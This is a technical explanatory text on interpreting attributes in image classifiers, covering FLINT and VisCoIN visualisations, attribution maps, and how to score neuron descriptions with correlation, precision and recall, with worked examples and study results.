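One explanation is that these neurons have several meanings and each collection reveals a different one. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt this because the label from one collection usually scored below 0.04, Network Dissection's threshold for a match, in the other. But the low scores don't completely rule out this explanation, because a neuron that responds to pool tables will not score well on "pool table" in a collection with very few of them.

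Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images (roughly 1,200) and 0.5% of ADE20k's (roughly 100). A neuron that responds weakly to dogs and strongly to some piece of furniture could easily have dogs among its top samples in Pascal and none in ADE20k.

Some of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. "Runway" and "airplane" may well describe the same photographs, with the label depending on what annotators marked in each collection. People looking at the top images don't depend on those annotations, so their descriptions would probably agree somewhat more often than the labels did, although they would still be looking at different images from each collection.

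Methods that start from a concept and look for its direction in the network have the same weakness. For 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned a direction from each collection. Both directions could generally be used to detect their concept well, but the average cosine similarity between them was only 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction evidently depends a good deal on the images used to find it, even when the concept has the same name.

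Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set that resembles the model's training data. This makes sense for explaining how the model behaves on familiar pictures, and FLINT's samples come from the training set itself, in line with this advice. But such a probe set also repeats the coincidences of the training data, such as birds that always sit on branches.

It therefore helps to rank a second, different collection and compare the highest activations as well as the pictures. If a unit reaches 9 in the first collection but only 2 in the second, the top samples from the second are poor matches and should carry little weight. If it reaches 9 in both but the pictures show different things, the description needs to cover both kinds of thing.

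## Finding which feature of a sample matters

A ranking returns whole pictures, but usually only part of a picture raises its score. Researchers can look for that part by changing the picture and seeing how the score changes, which is how activation maximisation and attribution maps work. They can also change the score and see how a picture computed from it changes, which requires a decoder or an image generator. The two approaches can give different answers for the same attribute, because a score often carries information about a picture beyond the one feature that raised it.

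### Activation maximisation with partial initialisation

The optimisation that produces FLINT's synthetic visualisations starts from a faint copy of a maximum activating sample instead of random noise. Parekh and colleagues call it activation maximisation with partial initialisation, and it is their main tool for interpreting the attributes. On Fashion-MNIST, the program does the following:

1. Take one of the three top samples for a class-attribute pair and multiply every pixel by 0.3.
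2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the objective given below.
3. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the objective.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the picture has changed 300 times.

The objective for attribute j is

2 · φ_j(x) − 6 · TV(x) − 10 · Bo(x)

where φ_j(x) is the activation.

**Total variation**, TV(x), measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. One common version adds up the absolute differences, so a row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1. With a weight of 6, the speckled row is penalised by 12 more than the smooth one. The activation has a weight of 2, so speckles help only if they raise the activation by more than 6. Without this term, the program would tend to cover the picture with fine noise that activates the attribute but means nothing to a viewer.

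**The out-of-range penalty**, Bo(x), discourages pixel values outside these pictures' normal range of 0 (black) to 1 (white). Without it, the program could raise the activation by making a few pixels 50 times as bright as white.

The program uses Adam, a standard optimisation method that adjusts the step size separately for each pixel. The learning rate starts at 0.05 and halves every 50 steps. Adam typically changes a pixel by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so a pixel can move by about 2.5 in the first 50 steps, more than the whole range from black to white, but by less than 0.08 in the last 50. The late steps therefore only refine the pattern formed in the early ones.

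The faint start avoids the problems of two more obvious starting points. If the program began with the full-strength pullover, the sleeves, hem and torso would already be in place, and a viewer would struggle to tell which ones it had strengthened. A black picture might give the program no basis for choosing which pixels to change, because an attribute's score can't fall below zero and might stay there after a slight change to any pixel.

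At 0.3 of its brightness, the garment is still visible enough to guide the optimisation but can be brightened a lot. A sleeve pixel with a value of 0.8 starts at 0.24 and may finish near 1. A torso pixel that has no effect on the score stays dim or fades, because the total variation term penalises contrast between the torso and the background. Parekh and colleagues describe this as letting the optimisation "fill out" the picture with the attribute's pattern.

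The starting brightness is a matter of judgement, because a brighter start keeps more of the original picture but a fainter one gives the program less guidance. The first version of FLINT started at 0.1. The current one uses 0.4 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and raises both penalties to 20.

### What the outputs show about sleeves and heels

Parekh and colleagues interpreted the pattern in the outputs for attribute 24 as long sleeves. They found the same pattern when they explained predictions for test images, so the description doesn't depend only on a few unusual training images.

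The program's outputs can also provide evidence against other features that could explain the samples. If the attribute measured how much of the frame is bright, the program should brighten the torso as much as the sleeves, and probably fill the gaps between them. If the attribute responded to the neckline, the sleeves should stay dim. The garment's outline is harder to exclude because sleeves form most of a pullover's left and right edges, so an attribute for a wide outline could also lead the program to brighten them.

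The outputs are more useful for the heeled sandals of attribute 5, because they separate the thin diagonal stroke, with empty space around it, from the other features that come with a heel.

Dimming gives better evidence about the stroke than about the empty space. Most of the pixels around a heel are already black in the sample, and the program leaves them black whether the attribute needs them dark or ignores them. Brightening these pixels and checking whether the score falls would distinguish the two cases. The same limitation could hide the importance of the empty space below a T-shirt's short sleeves, which seemed to matter to the network that Yeganejou and colleagues studied.

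With sketches, the program sometimes repeats a pattern, which can help show which feature matters. For one QuickDraw attribute, it drew several half-strokes of a banana, which suggests that the curve matters more than the whole fruit. For another, which supports "cow", "dog" and "ant", it mainly drew upright strokes like legs, but also strokes that belong to the head and body, so "legs" would be a fair but incomplete short description.

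The optimisation can also fail. When Parekh and colleagues trained FLINT without the reconstruction loss, one attribute supported both "apple" and "carrot", and the optimisation failed on three of the four pictures they tried. A viewer who sees this failure can at least suspect that something may be wrong with the attribute, but might not suspect it from a row of ordinary-looking top samples.

### A survey of the descriptions

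Parekh and colleagues checked some of their descriptions with 20 people, using ten QuickDraw attributes that covered 17 class-attribute pairs. For each attribute, respondents saw the three top samples and the matching outputs for every class it supports, along with the researchers' description. They rated how strongly they agreed that the description fitted the patterns in the outputs.

Four of the ten descriptions were deliberately false. Each described the same objects but named a part or property that the outputs did not emphasise, so respondents couldn't reject it just for mentioning the wrong animal.

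| Description | Agreed | Disagreed | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 77.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| False | 8.8% | 83.7% | 7.5% |

People could usually tell correct descriptions from false ones. If all 20 people answered every question, they accepted a correct description in 93 of 120 answers and rejected a false one in 67 of 80.

However, the survey doesn't measure what the optimisation adds, because nobody saw the samples alone. The false descriptions would have suited that comparison, since a sketch of a cow may have both legs and a blotted belly, whichever of them activates the attribute. People who saw only the samples would probably have accepted either description quite often. If they had rejected the false ones as reliably without the outputs, the optimisation wouldn't have been needed to rule them out.

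The question was also about the outputs rather than the attribute's behavior, so respondents could correctly describe an output that misrepresented the attribute and still be wrong about the attribute. Their task was easier than finding a description without help, and at least 16 of them had a master's degree or higher in a field close to computer science, electrical engineering or statistics. We also can't assume that the outputs helped, since synthetic images were often less useful than real ones in the human studies of other networks.

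### Attribution maps

An attribution map marks the pixels of a picture that most affect the score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with a pixel's value. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the gradient for that pixel is 3. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all pixels, whereas the optimisation needs 300 passes.

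In the first version of FLINT, Parekh and colleagues used plain gradients for the small network that classifies digits and guided backpropagation for the larger network that classifies sketches. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the layers. One attribute in the sketch model supports "dog" and "lion", and its optimised outputs suggested that it responds to curves shaped like a dog's ears. The guided backpropagation maps were strongest on the same curves, which supports this description.

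A map shows where the important pixels are, but not what matters about them. If it highlights the sleeves of a pullover, the attribute could depend on their length, their brightness or their edges. This may be why people in the human studies did no better when they saw only the most important patch of each sample in focus.

Gradients also describe only small changes. Suppose an attribute's score equals the brightness of the brighter sleeve, and the left sleeve is at 0.9 and the right at 0.8. The gradient is then positive for the left sleeve and zero for the right, so the map shows only the left sleeve. But erasing the left sleeve would lower the score only to 0.8, because the right sleeve would then be the brighter one.

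### Decoding the picture without one attribute

A researcher can also set one attribute's score to zero, run FLINT's decoder and compare the result with the usual reconstruction. The difference shows what the decoder used that score for. This takes even less compute than a gradient map, since the decoder for Fashion-MNIST has only about 3,000 parameters. Parekh and colleagues used this method on the two QuickDraw attributes for cats' ears that had looked interchangeable.

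They warn that the comparison may reveal little because attributes can be entangled, meaning that several carry overlapping information. Suppose two attributes each add 0.9 to the brightness of the sleeves, and the decoder can't output a brightness above 1. The sleeves have a brightness of 1 with both attributes and 0.9 with either one removed. A viewer would hardly see the difference and might conclude that neither attribute affects the sleeves.

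The decoder can also draw features that don't affect the score. If almost every heeled sandal has a sloping sole, the decoder will learn to draw a sloping sole when the score on a heel attribute is high. Setting the score to zero may then flatten the sole, even if only the heel activates the attribute. An attribution map of the same sandal might mark the heel alone. Here the map is the better guide to what raises the score, and the decoder shows what else tends to appear with a high score.

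### Editing a photograph through one attribute

These tools work less well on larger photographs. The optimised images tend to fill with repeated fragments of a pattern, and viewers may not recognise what the fragments represent. Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues give an example from the bird dataset, where FLINT's output for an attribute that responds to yellow heads is hard to recognise as a yellow head. Their alternative, VisCoIN, replaces the decoder with an existing generator that can produce realistic pictures.

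Such a generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Similar vectors usually give similar pictures, so gradual movement through the space of possible vectors (the latent space) changes the picture gradually. VisCoIN adds a small network, the concept translator Ω, which converts the attribute scores Φ(x) into a latent vector. The generator G then produces the reconstruction

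x̃ = G(Ω(Φ(x)))

Training changes only the parts that compute the attributes, translate them and combine them into a prediction, while the original classifier and the generator stay fixed. It rewards reconstructions that match the original image pixel by pixel, resemble it on a learned measure of visual similarity, and lead the classifier to the same prediction.

To see what an attribute stands for, a researcher multiplies its activation by some factor, leaves the other activations unchanged and generates the picture again. A factor of 0 removes the attribute, a factor of 1 gives the ordinary reconstruction, and a factor of 4 exaggerates the attribute.

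In the simplest versions, the translator is a single linear layer, so changing one attribute's score moves the latent vector along a straight line. Suppose the latent vector has two numbers, and the translator multiplies one attribute's score by (2, 1) and the other's by (0, 3), then adds the results. If both scores are 1, the latent vector is (2, 4). Raising the first score to 4 moves it to (8, 7). Multiplying a score by a large factor can move the vector far from those of ordinary pictures, and Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues considered the results reliable only up to a factor of about 3 or 4. They also note that a straight line may not be the best path through the latent space.

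For one cowbird species, raising one activation enlarged the bird's red eye. Subtracting the ordinary reconstruction from the exaggerated one can help locate such a change. But it may miss changes that darken the picture, such as blacker feathers, unless the viewer also subtracts in the reverse order.

In the main version of VisCoIN, the attributes do not control the whole picture. Its generator, StyleGAN2-ADA, needs 14 latent vectors for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, ranging from coarse structure to fine detail. The attribute scores alone did not reproduce the photographs well enough, so the researchers added a second set of numbers, Φ′(x), with no requirement to be interpretable:

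x̃ = G(Ω(Φ(x), Φ′(x)))

Φ′ determines the first three vectors and the last two, and the attributes determine the nine in between. If an attribute responds to something that the five vectors from Φ′ control, changing the attribute's activation probably won't show what that is.

### How well the edits represent the attributes

Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues tested VisCoIN on faces labelled young or old (CelebA-HQ), 200 species of birds (CUB-200) and 196 models of cars (Stanford Cars). It used 64 attributes for the faces and 256 for each of the other datasets. Its accuracy on the birds was 79.4%, close to the original classifier's 80.6%.

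Their measure of **faithfulness** tests whether the relevant attributes carry visual information that matters to the prediction. For each picture, they set every attribute with a relevance above a threshold to zero, generated the picture again and measured the fall in the probability of the predicted class c:

FF(x) = g(x̃)_c − g(x_rem)_c

Here g gives the model's probabilities and x_rem is the picture generated without those attributes. The researchers report the median over 1,000 test pictures.

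Their measure of **consistency** tests whether raising an activation changes different pictures in a similar way. For each attribute, they took 100 pictures that activated it strongly and generated two versions of each, one with the activation at zero and one with it at twice the highest value among the 100. They trained a simple classifier on the outputs of an intermediate layer to tell the two versions apart, and tested it on versions of other pictures. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

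| Dataset | Faithfulness, random attributes | Faithfulness, FLINT | Faithfulness, VisCoIN | Consistency, FLINT | Consistency, VisCoIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.018 | 0.201 | 0.171 | 82.6% | 85.5% |
| Birds | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.146 | 72.6% | 85.0% |
| Cars | 0.016 | below 0.001 | 0.118 | 70.0% | 82.7% |

The faithfulness figures are for a relevance threshold of 0.2. On the birds and cars, FLINT does no better than a random choice of attributes, but the cause may be its decoder rather than the attributes. When the researchers fed reconstructed bird pictures back into each model, FLINT classified only 4.5% of them correctly, compared with 58% for VisCoIN. If the model already gives the right class hardly any probability, removing attributes can't lower it much.

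VisCoIN's faithfulness also depends heavily on a training reward for reconstructions that lead to the same prediction as the original image. Removing this reward lowered faithfulness on the birds from 0.146 to 0.001. Doubling it raised faithfulness to 0.236 but made the reconstructions look less like the originals. The researchers suggest that a strong reward may lead the model to add spurious features that the classifier picks up. Faithfulness therefore partly measures how well the system has learned to produce pictures that its classifier recognises.

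A further test on the birds helps show which feature changes. The dataset has labels for 312 properties of bird parts, and the researchers trained a network to predict them. For each attribute, they found the property whose predicted probability most often rose by more than 0.1 when they increased the activation from zero to three times its highest value. On average, the probability of this property rose by that much in 64% of the pictures with VisCoIN and in 40% with FLINT. The test covers only the property that changes most consistently, so several others could change with it even when the result is high.

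We don't yet know whether people understand these edits better than top samples or optimised images. The researchers named the attributes themselves after looking at the pictures, and left for future work a human study comparing visualisations with text descriptions.

### Changing one number at a time on clothes

An image generator helps less on Fashion-MNIST, where Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues used 25 attributes and a β-VAE. This network compresses each picture into 48 numbers and rebuilds the picture from them, and its training encourages those numbers to vary independently. VisCoIN's reconstructions were slightly more accurate than FLINT's (mean squared error of 0.029 against 0.031), but FLINT was slightly more consistent (96.2% against 94.3%).

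According to the researchers, an ordinary decoder can already produce clear enough pictures of small grey clothes. Someone studying attribute 24 could therefore use FLINT's own decoder, raising the attribute's score as well as setting it to zero. If the sleeves grew longer as the score rose and the torso stayed the same, that would fit the description better than a change in the whole garment would.

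*Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* describes similar edits with a model that compresses and rebuilds pictures but doesn't classify them. The model uses only a few of the numbers in its code for each picture, and training encourages it to use the same ones for pictures of the same class. The researchers changed one number in a picture's code and decoded the result. Changing the tenth number, which the classes of upper-body clothing share, made garments longer or shorter. Changing the 28th, which boots, sandals and sneakers share, made the heel more or less prominent.

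Encouraging each class to use the same numbers seems to have helped. In an earlier type of model without this requirement, two numbers were active for every class of clothing, but changing them revealed no common feature the researchers could interpret.

The evidence for garment length and heels is example pictures, with no measurement of what else changed. Length is particularly hard to isolate when every garment fills the frame, because longer garments then tend to look narrower, and a model trained on these pictures may change both together.

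The edits also explain only the model's own code, so finding a number that controls the heel doesn't show that any classifier uses heels. A researcher could still use this model to test a classifier, for example by generating versions of one sandal with an increasingly prominent heel and recording FLINT's attribute 5 on each. A steady rise would support the heel description, provided the rest of the sandal stayed much the same.

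### Unnatural pictures and linked features

An optimised image can differ so much from a photograph that it shows little about how the network normally behaves. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues found in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024) that standard networks process such images largely along different paths from natural ones. FLINT may reduce this problem by starting from a real sample, but the problem remains because 300 optimisation steps are enough to change every pixel completely.

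A simple precaution is to print the activation under each optimised image. If the top real pullover scores 9 and the optimised image scores 40, the optimised image scores far above any real pullover. A better check is to erase from the real pullover what the optimised image emphasised and see whether the score falls, as with the contrast set for sleeves.

VisCoIN's exaggerated pictures look more like real photographs than FLINT's optimised images do. For the birds, VisCoIN's pictures had an FID of 11.7 and FLINT's had 26.6. FID is a standard measure of how far a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, so a lower score means a closer match.

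A generator that makes realistic edits has learned from real photographs which features occur together, so it may also change them together. On the faces, raising one activation made the eyes squint and the beard more prominent. With a different generator, one attribute controlled both a smile and long hair. The viewer still can't tell from such an edit whether the attribute responds to both features or only to one.

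Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues acknowledge that an attribute may not match a single human concept, but argue that VisCoIN at least makes such cases easier to notice. That seems right, but noticing a mixture doesn't show which feature matters. To find out, a researcher could make one version of the ordinary reconstruction with only the beard from the exaggerated picture and another with only the eyes, then run both through the network. If the ordinary reconstruction scores 2, the version with the beard 7 and the version with the eyes 2.5, the beard is mainly responsible.

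Running the edited pictures through the network also checks whether they produce the intended activation, which neither faithfulness nor consistency measures. VisCoIN sets an activation to a chosen value and generates a picture from it, but the network may not give that picture a similar activation. If the activation hardly rises, the edit shows what the generator associates with the attribute rather than what activates it.

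A generator also can't show a feature it can't draw. If a generator of clothing images smooths away zips and buttons, raising an attribute that detects a coat's zip may produce no visible change, or change only the shape of the garment. A gradient map of a real coat could still mark the zip if it is visible in the small image.

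## Testing an explanation beyond the top samples

Researchers usually sum up an attribute in a few words, such as "long sleeves", after looking at samples, optimised images and edits. If the description is right, it should predict which unseen images activate the attribute and which don't. To test this, a researcher can write the description down, label held-out images for it, compare the labels with the activations over their whole range, and then look for images that would prove the description wrong.

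### Fixing the description and the labels

Two people working from the same description should label nearly all images the same way. They could disagree about whether "long sleeves" includes three-quarter sleeves or dresses. "Upper garment, other than a dress, with sleeves past the elbow" settles both questions. The labeller should not see the activations, because they may be tempted to count a three-quarter sleeve as long when the activation is high and as short when it isn't.

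Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, advise against evaluating a description on the images that suggested it, since it will probably fit those images better than others. FLINT takes its samples from the training images, so a description can be evaluated on the 10,000 test images of Fashion-MNIST. A researcher who expects to revise the description should split the test images in half beforehand, so that a revision based on one half can be tested on the other.

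### A worked example

Suppose an attribute counts as active when its score exceeds a threshold chosen beforehand, and it is active on 2,000 of the 10,000 test images: 900 pullovers, 850 coats and 250 shirts. Someone who saw only the top samples from the class "pullover" might name the attribute "pullover". That name would fit every sample they saw, because all the candidates were pullovers.

To score a description, count the images that activate the attribute (A), the images that fit the description (F) and the images that do both (B). Recall is the share of activating images that fit, B / A. Precision is the share of fitting images that activate, B / F. With N images in total, the correlation is

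(N · B − A · F) / √(A · (N − A) · F · (N − F))

This is the Pearson correlation for two quantities that are each either 0 or 1. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the description and the attribute are independent. The test set contains 1,000 pullovers, so by chance about 2,000 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 200 of them would be active. The numerator measures how far the actual overlap of 900 exceeds 200.

For "pullover", recall is 900 / 2,000 = 45% and precision is 900 / 1,000 = 90%. The correlation is

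(10,000 × 900 − 2,000 × 1,000) / √(2,000 × 8,000 × 1,000 × 9,000) = 7,000,000 / 12,000,000 = 0.58

Now suppose 2,500 test images show a long-sleeved upper garment, and 1,990 of these activate the attribute. Recall is 1,990 / 2,000 = 99.5%, precision is 1,990 / 2,500 = 79.6%, and the correlation is

(10,000 × 1,990 − 2,000 × 2,500) / √(2,000 × 8,000 × 2,500 × 7,500) = 14,900,000 / 17,320,508 = 0.86

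The table adds a third description that is much too broad. It covers all the pullovers, coats, shirts, T-shirts and dresses.

| Description | Images that fit | Of these, active | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pullover | 1,000 | 900 | 45% | 90% | 0.58 |
| Long-sleeved upper garment | 2,500 | 1,990 | 99.5% | 79.6% | 0.86 |
| Garment that covers the torso | 5,000 | 2,000 | 100% | 40% | 0.50 |

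Precision alone would favour "pullover", and recall alone would favour "garment that covers the torso". Correlation ranks the long-sleeved description first. So does plain accuracy in this case, which is the share of images on which description and attribute agree. But accuracy can be misleading, because a description that fits no image agrees with the attribute on the 8,000 inactive images and so scores 80%, while the torso description scores only 70%.

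### Why rating the top samples measures only recall

The most common check on a description is to show people the top samples and ask whether the words fit. If 15 of 16 images fit, the description scores 94%. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this score measures recall, where "active" means being among the top 16. Measuring precision requires counting all the images that fit the description, including those far down the ranking, which the raters haven't seen. "Garment that covers the torso" would therefore get full marks, and so would the broader "picture of clothing".

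If the test used only samples from the class "pullover", the description "pullover" would also get a perfect score, although its recall over the whole test set is only 45%.

Some papers use "precision" and "recall" the other way round. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* treated a unit as a detector for the described concept, so the share of top images that fit the description is the detector's precision. The same quantity can have either name, so it helps to check which convention a paper follows before comparing its figures with others.

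This check is popular largely because it requires less labeling. Recall needs labels only for the activating images, which may be a few dozen, while the correlation needs labels for the whole probe set.

### Comparing over the whole range

Counting images as simply active or inactive hides how the fit changes down the ranking. Suppose the attribute's activations were distributed like this:

| Rank by activation | Images | Fit "pullover" | Fit "long-sleeved upper garment" |
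|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 101–1,000 | 900 | 67% | 99.8% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 99.2% |
| Inactive | 8,000 | 1.3% | 6.4% |

Here even a ranking of the entire test set starts with a hundred pullovers. Further down, "pullover" fits the images less and less well, while the long-sleeved description keeps fitting until the attribute no longer activates.

The threshold can determine which description fits better. If only the first 1,000 images counted as active, 700 of them would be pullovers and 998 would have long sleeves. The correlation for "pullover" would rise to 0.67, and the one for "long-sleeved upper garment" would fall to 0.58 because 1,502 long-sleeved garments would count as inactive. A researcher could support either description by trying several thresholds and reporting only the one that favors it.

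Correlating the labels with the raw activations avoids the threshold, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that measures using the full values do somewhat better than those that reduce them to yes or no. But the correlation still gives the strongest activations more weight. If four images have activations of 9, 3, 0 and 0, a description that fits only the first has a correlation of 0.94, while one that fits the first two has a correlation of 0.82. It therefore helps to print a table like the one above next to the score.

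Researchers disagree about how much the lower part of the activation range matters. Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SuperActivators*, argue that for directions that stand for named concepts, only the tail of the activations carries a reliable signal. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* accepts that extreme activations give a good approximation for many purposes, but argues that looking only at them misses valuable information.

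The purpose probably determines which of these matters more. Someone who wants to use an attribute to find long sleeves in new pictures can set a high threshold and ignore everything below it. But lower activations matter for understanding what the attribute does in the classifier, since Oikarinen and Weng measured Top Impact and found that most of a typical channel's effect lay outside the top tenth of images. A description that holds only at the highest activations should at least include that limit.

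### Trying to refute the description

The images on which the labels and the attribute disagree are the most useful to look at next. For the long-sleeved description, there are 510 images that fit the description but don't activate the attribute, and 10 that activate it but don't fit the description, for a total of 520.

Since 900 pullovers and 850 coats are active, only 250 from these two classes are inactive. At least 260 of the 510 must therefore be shirts or long-sleeved tops. That is too many to attribute to noise, so the attribute may depend on something besides long sleeves that most pullovers and coats have and many shirts lack, such as thick sleeves or plain fabric. Comparing the inactive shirts with the 250 active ones might show what it is. Any revised description must then go through the first step again, with images not used to revise it.

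The researcher should also score the rival features. Suppose 2,400 test images have a wide outline, and 1,950 of these are active. The correlation is 0.86, the same as for long sleeves to two decimal places. Only a contrast set, like the one with erased sleeves and filled gaps, can show which feature drives the activations. A high correlation shows that a description predicts the activations well in this collection, but not that the described feature causes them.

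### Two sanity checks for the score itself

The worked example suggests that some scores can't detect a description that is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this systematically for 18 scores from the literature and from standard statistics. They start with a description known to suit a unit and damage its labels in one of two ways:

- In the **missing labels test**, each fitting image loses its label with a probability of one half. The description becomes too narrow, as if "cat" had turned into "black cat".
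- In the **extra labels test**, random images that don't fit receive a label until the number of labels has roughly doubled. The description becomes too broad, as if "dog" had turned into "animal".

A sound score should fall in both cases. Here is what happens to the long-sleeved description, on average:

| Labels | Images that fit | Of these, active | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
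| Original | 2,500 | 1,990 | 99.5% | 79.6% | 0.86 |
| Half removed | 1,250 | 995 | 49.8% | 79.6% | 0.56 |
| Doubled | 5,000 | 1,993 | 99.7% | 39.9% | 0.50 |

Removing half the labels doesn't change precision. Adding 2,500 wrong labels raises recall slightly, because about three of them fall on active images that had no label.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on real units in eight settings, covering vision and language models, and on simulated units that match a description perfectly. They counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and required this in over 90% of cases in every test. These are the results on real units for the best-known scores:

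| Score | Fell with labels missing | Fell with labels added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
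| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |

Cosine similarity and AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, also pass. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Intersection over union is the number of images that both fit and activate, divided by the number that do at least one. For "pullover", F1 is 0.60 and intersection over union is 0.43. These two measures always rank descriptions in the same order, so reporting one is enough.

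AUC is roughly the probability that a random active image fits the description better than a random inactive one. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the two-way choice task from the human studies as close to AUC, so AUC's failure is also evidence against that task.

Most of the failures come from units that are rarely active. If a unit responds to ten images in 10,000 and a description fits exactly those ten, the description's accuracy is 100%. Removing half the labels creates five errors and lowers the accuracy to 99.95%, which is too small a change to count. Similarly, AUC barely changes when extra labels are added, because ten wrong labels among 9,990 inactive images have little effect. When units were active on more than a tenth of the images, every score except recall fell noticeably with the extra labels. The choice of score therefore matters less for an attribute that is active on a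 fifth of Fashion-MNIST than for sparse autoencoders, whose units are mostly inactive.

The top-and-random sample was designed to save labels while still looking beyond the top, so its failure is less obvious. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 images from the top 0.2% and 25 at random. If a description fits 1% of all images and someone doubles the number of labels by adding wrong ones, each random image has about a 1% chance of carrying a wrong label. The chance that all 25 are clean, and that the sample therefore misses the error, is 0.99²⁵, or 78%. This is consistent with the simulation, where the correlation fell in only 22.6% of cases for units of this frequency.

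Evaluations that use image generators have the opposite weakness. They typically treat the images generated from a description as matching it and assume that no image in an ordinary dataset does. If the description is "pullover" and the dataset contains real pullovers, those images are wrongly counted as not matching. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated images only to estimate precision, then combining it with recall from human raters into an F1 score.

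The two tests are meant as a minimum, and a score can pass them without being good. Cosine similarity passes, but adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes it a great deal, while the correlation stays the same. The tests use random labels, but real mistakes are not random, since someone who writes "animal" for "dog" adds cats and horses rather than arbitrary pictures. The results were essentially the same when the researchers used real broader categories instead.

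They also compared the scores on units whose meaning is known, mostly output neurons, by checking whether correct descriptions scored higher than incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0, correlation reached 0.88, recall 0.67 and the top-and-random correlation 0.66. But precision reached 0.80, almost the same as the F1 score's 0.81, so a score that fails a sanity check can still be useful in practice. The researchers caution that output neurons may differ from hidden ones.

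### Labelling fewer images

Labeling 10,000 images for every attribute takes a lot of work, but a smaller sample is enough if the calculation corrects for how the images were chosen.

In the worked example, a researcher could label 200 of the 2,000 active images and 400 of the 8,000 inactive ones. Suppose 199 of the labelled active images and 26 of the labelled inactive ones have long sleeves. Each labelled active image stands for 10 images and each inactive one for 20, so the full set has an estimated 1,990 active and 520 inactive images with long sleeves. These 600 labels give a precision of 79% and a correlation of 0.86, both very close to the true values. Without the weighting, the precision would seem to be 199 / 225, or 88%.

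The estimate is still rough. Allowing two standard errors on the 26 images, the number of inactive long-sleeved garments could be from about 320 to 720, and the precision from 73% to 86%. Most of the remaining labelling effort should therefore go into inactive images, although a display of top samples encourages labelling active ones.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues developed this approach for crowd workers in *Beyond Top Activations* (2026). They estimate that labelling 50,000 images for one unit and one description would cost about $600, and that evaluating a few thousand units could cost about $1 million. Random samples don't help much if the described feature is rare. If one image in a thousand has the feature, a random sample of 180 has only a 16% chance of including such an image.

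Their first technique is importance sampling. The best images to label are those that affect the correlation most, which are the ones where both the activation and the label lie far from their averages. The labels are unknown before the study, so SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a caption matches an image, supplies guesses. The program then draws images in proportion to

|(activation − its mean) × (guessed label − its mean)|

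and mixes in a share of 20% drawn evenly from the whole set, so that every image has some chance of selection even if SigLIP is wrong about it. Each image then receives a weight equal to its probability under even sampling divided by its actual probability. An image that was ten times as likely as usual to be drawn counts a tenth as much. According to the researchers, this reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

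The second technique deals with mistakes by the raters, who gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time in a trial with known labels. Such mistakes do the most damage when a feature is rare. If 100 of 10,000 images have the feature and three raters vote on each image, the majority vote would correctly mark about 87 of those 100, but would also mark about 1,330 images that don't have the feature.

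The researchers therefore pool the ratings with Bayes' rule, which combines the votes with a prior probability that the feature is present. With a prior of 5%, two votes for and one against give

0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 / (0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 + 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77) = 0.15

With two votes out of three in favour, a majority vote would count the feature as present, but the probability that it is present is only 15%. Three votes in favour raise the probability to 66%. The prior can also come from SigLIP. If SigLIP gives the image a 60% chance of having the feature, two votes out of three raise the probability to 83%. Pooling cuts the number of ratings needed to about a third, and the two techniques together make an evaluation about 40 times cheaper.

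### How well current descriptions do

These savings let the researchers test descriptions from five automated methods on 100 units in each of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. For each pair of unit and description, three raters judged 180 images. The 1,000 pairs cost $2,160 in total, compared with about $90,000 for the standard approach.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 |
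|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| INVERT | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| MAIA | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| DnD | 0.12 | 0.09 |

These are average correlations, calculated using a prior from SigLIP. Linear Explanations, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced together with their Top Impact measure, did best on both networks. It describes a unit by a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × snow + 1 × dog", which also predicts how strongly the unit should respond. In the study with human raters it could use only one concept per unit, so longer descriptions don't explain its lead.

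*Beyond Top Activations* attributes Linear Explanations' lead to its being the only tested method designed to explain the whole range of activations. MAIA and DnD, which use language models, start from the top images and tend to produce descriptions that are too specific and vary more in quality from unit to unit. This explanation is plausible and fits the earlier results on lower-ranked images, but the methods differ in many other ways, and the study did not vary the activation range alone.

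Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to find its descriptions, and the evaluation uses SigLIP for the prior, which seems to inflate the scores. With a plain majority vote, the average for Linear Explanations drops to 0.12 on both networks. It still ranks first on each, so the ranking looks more reliable than the size of the gaps.

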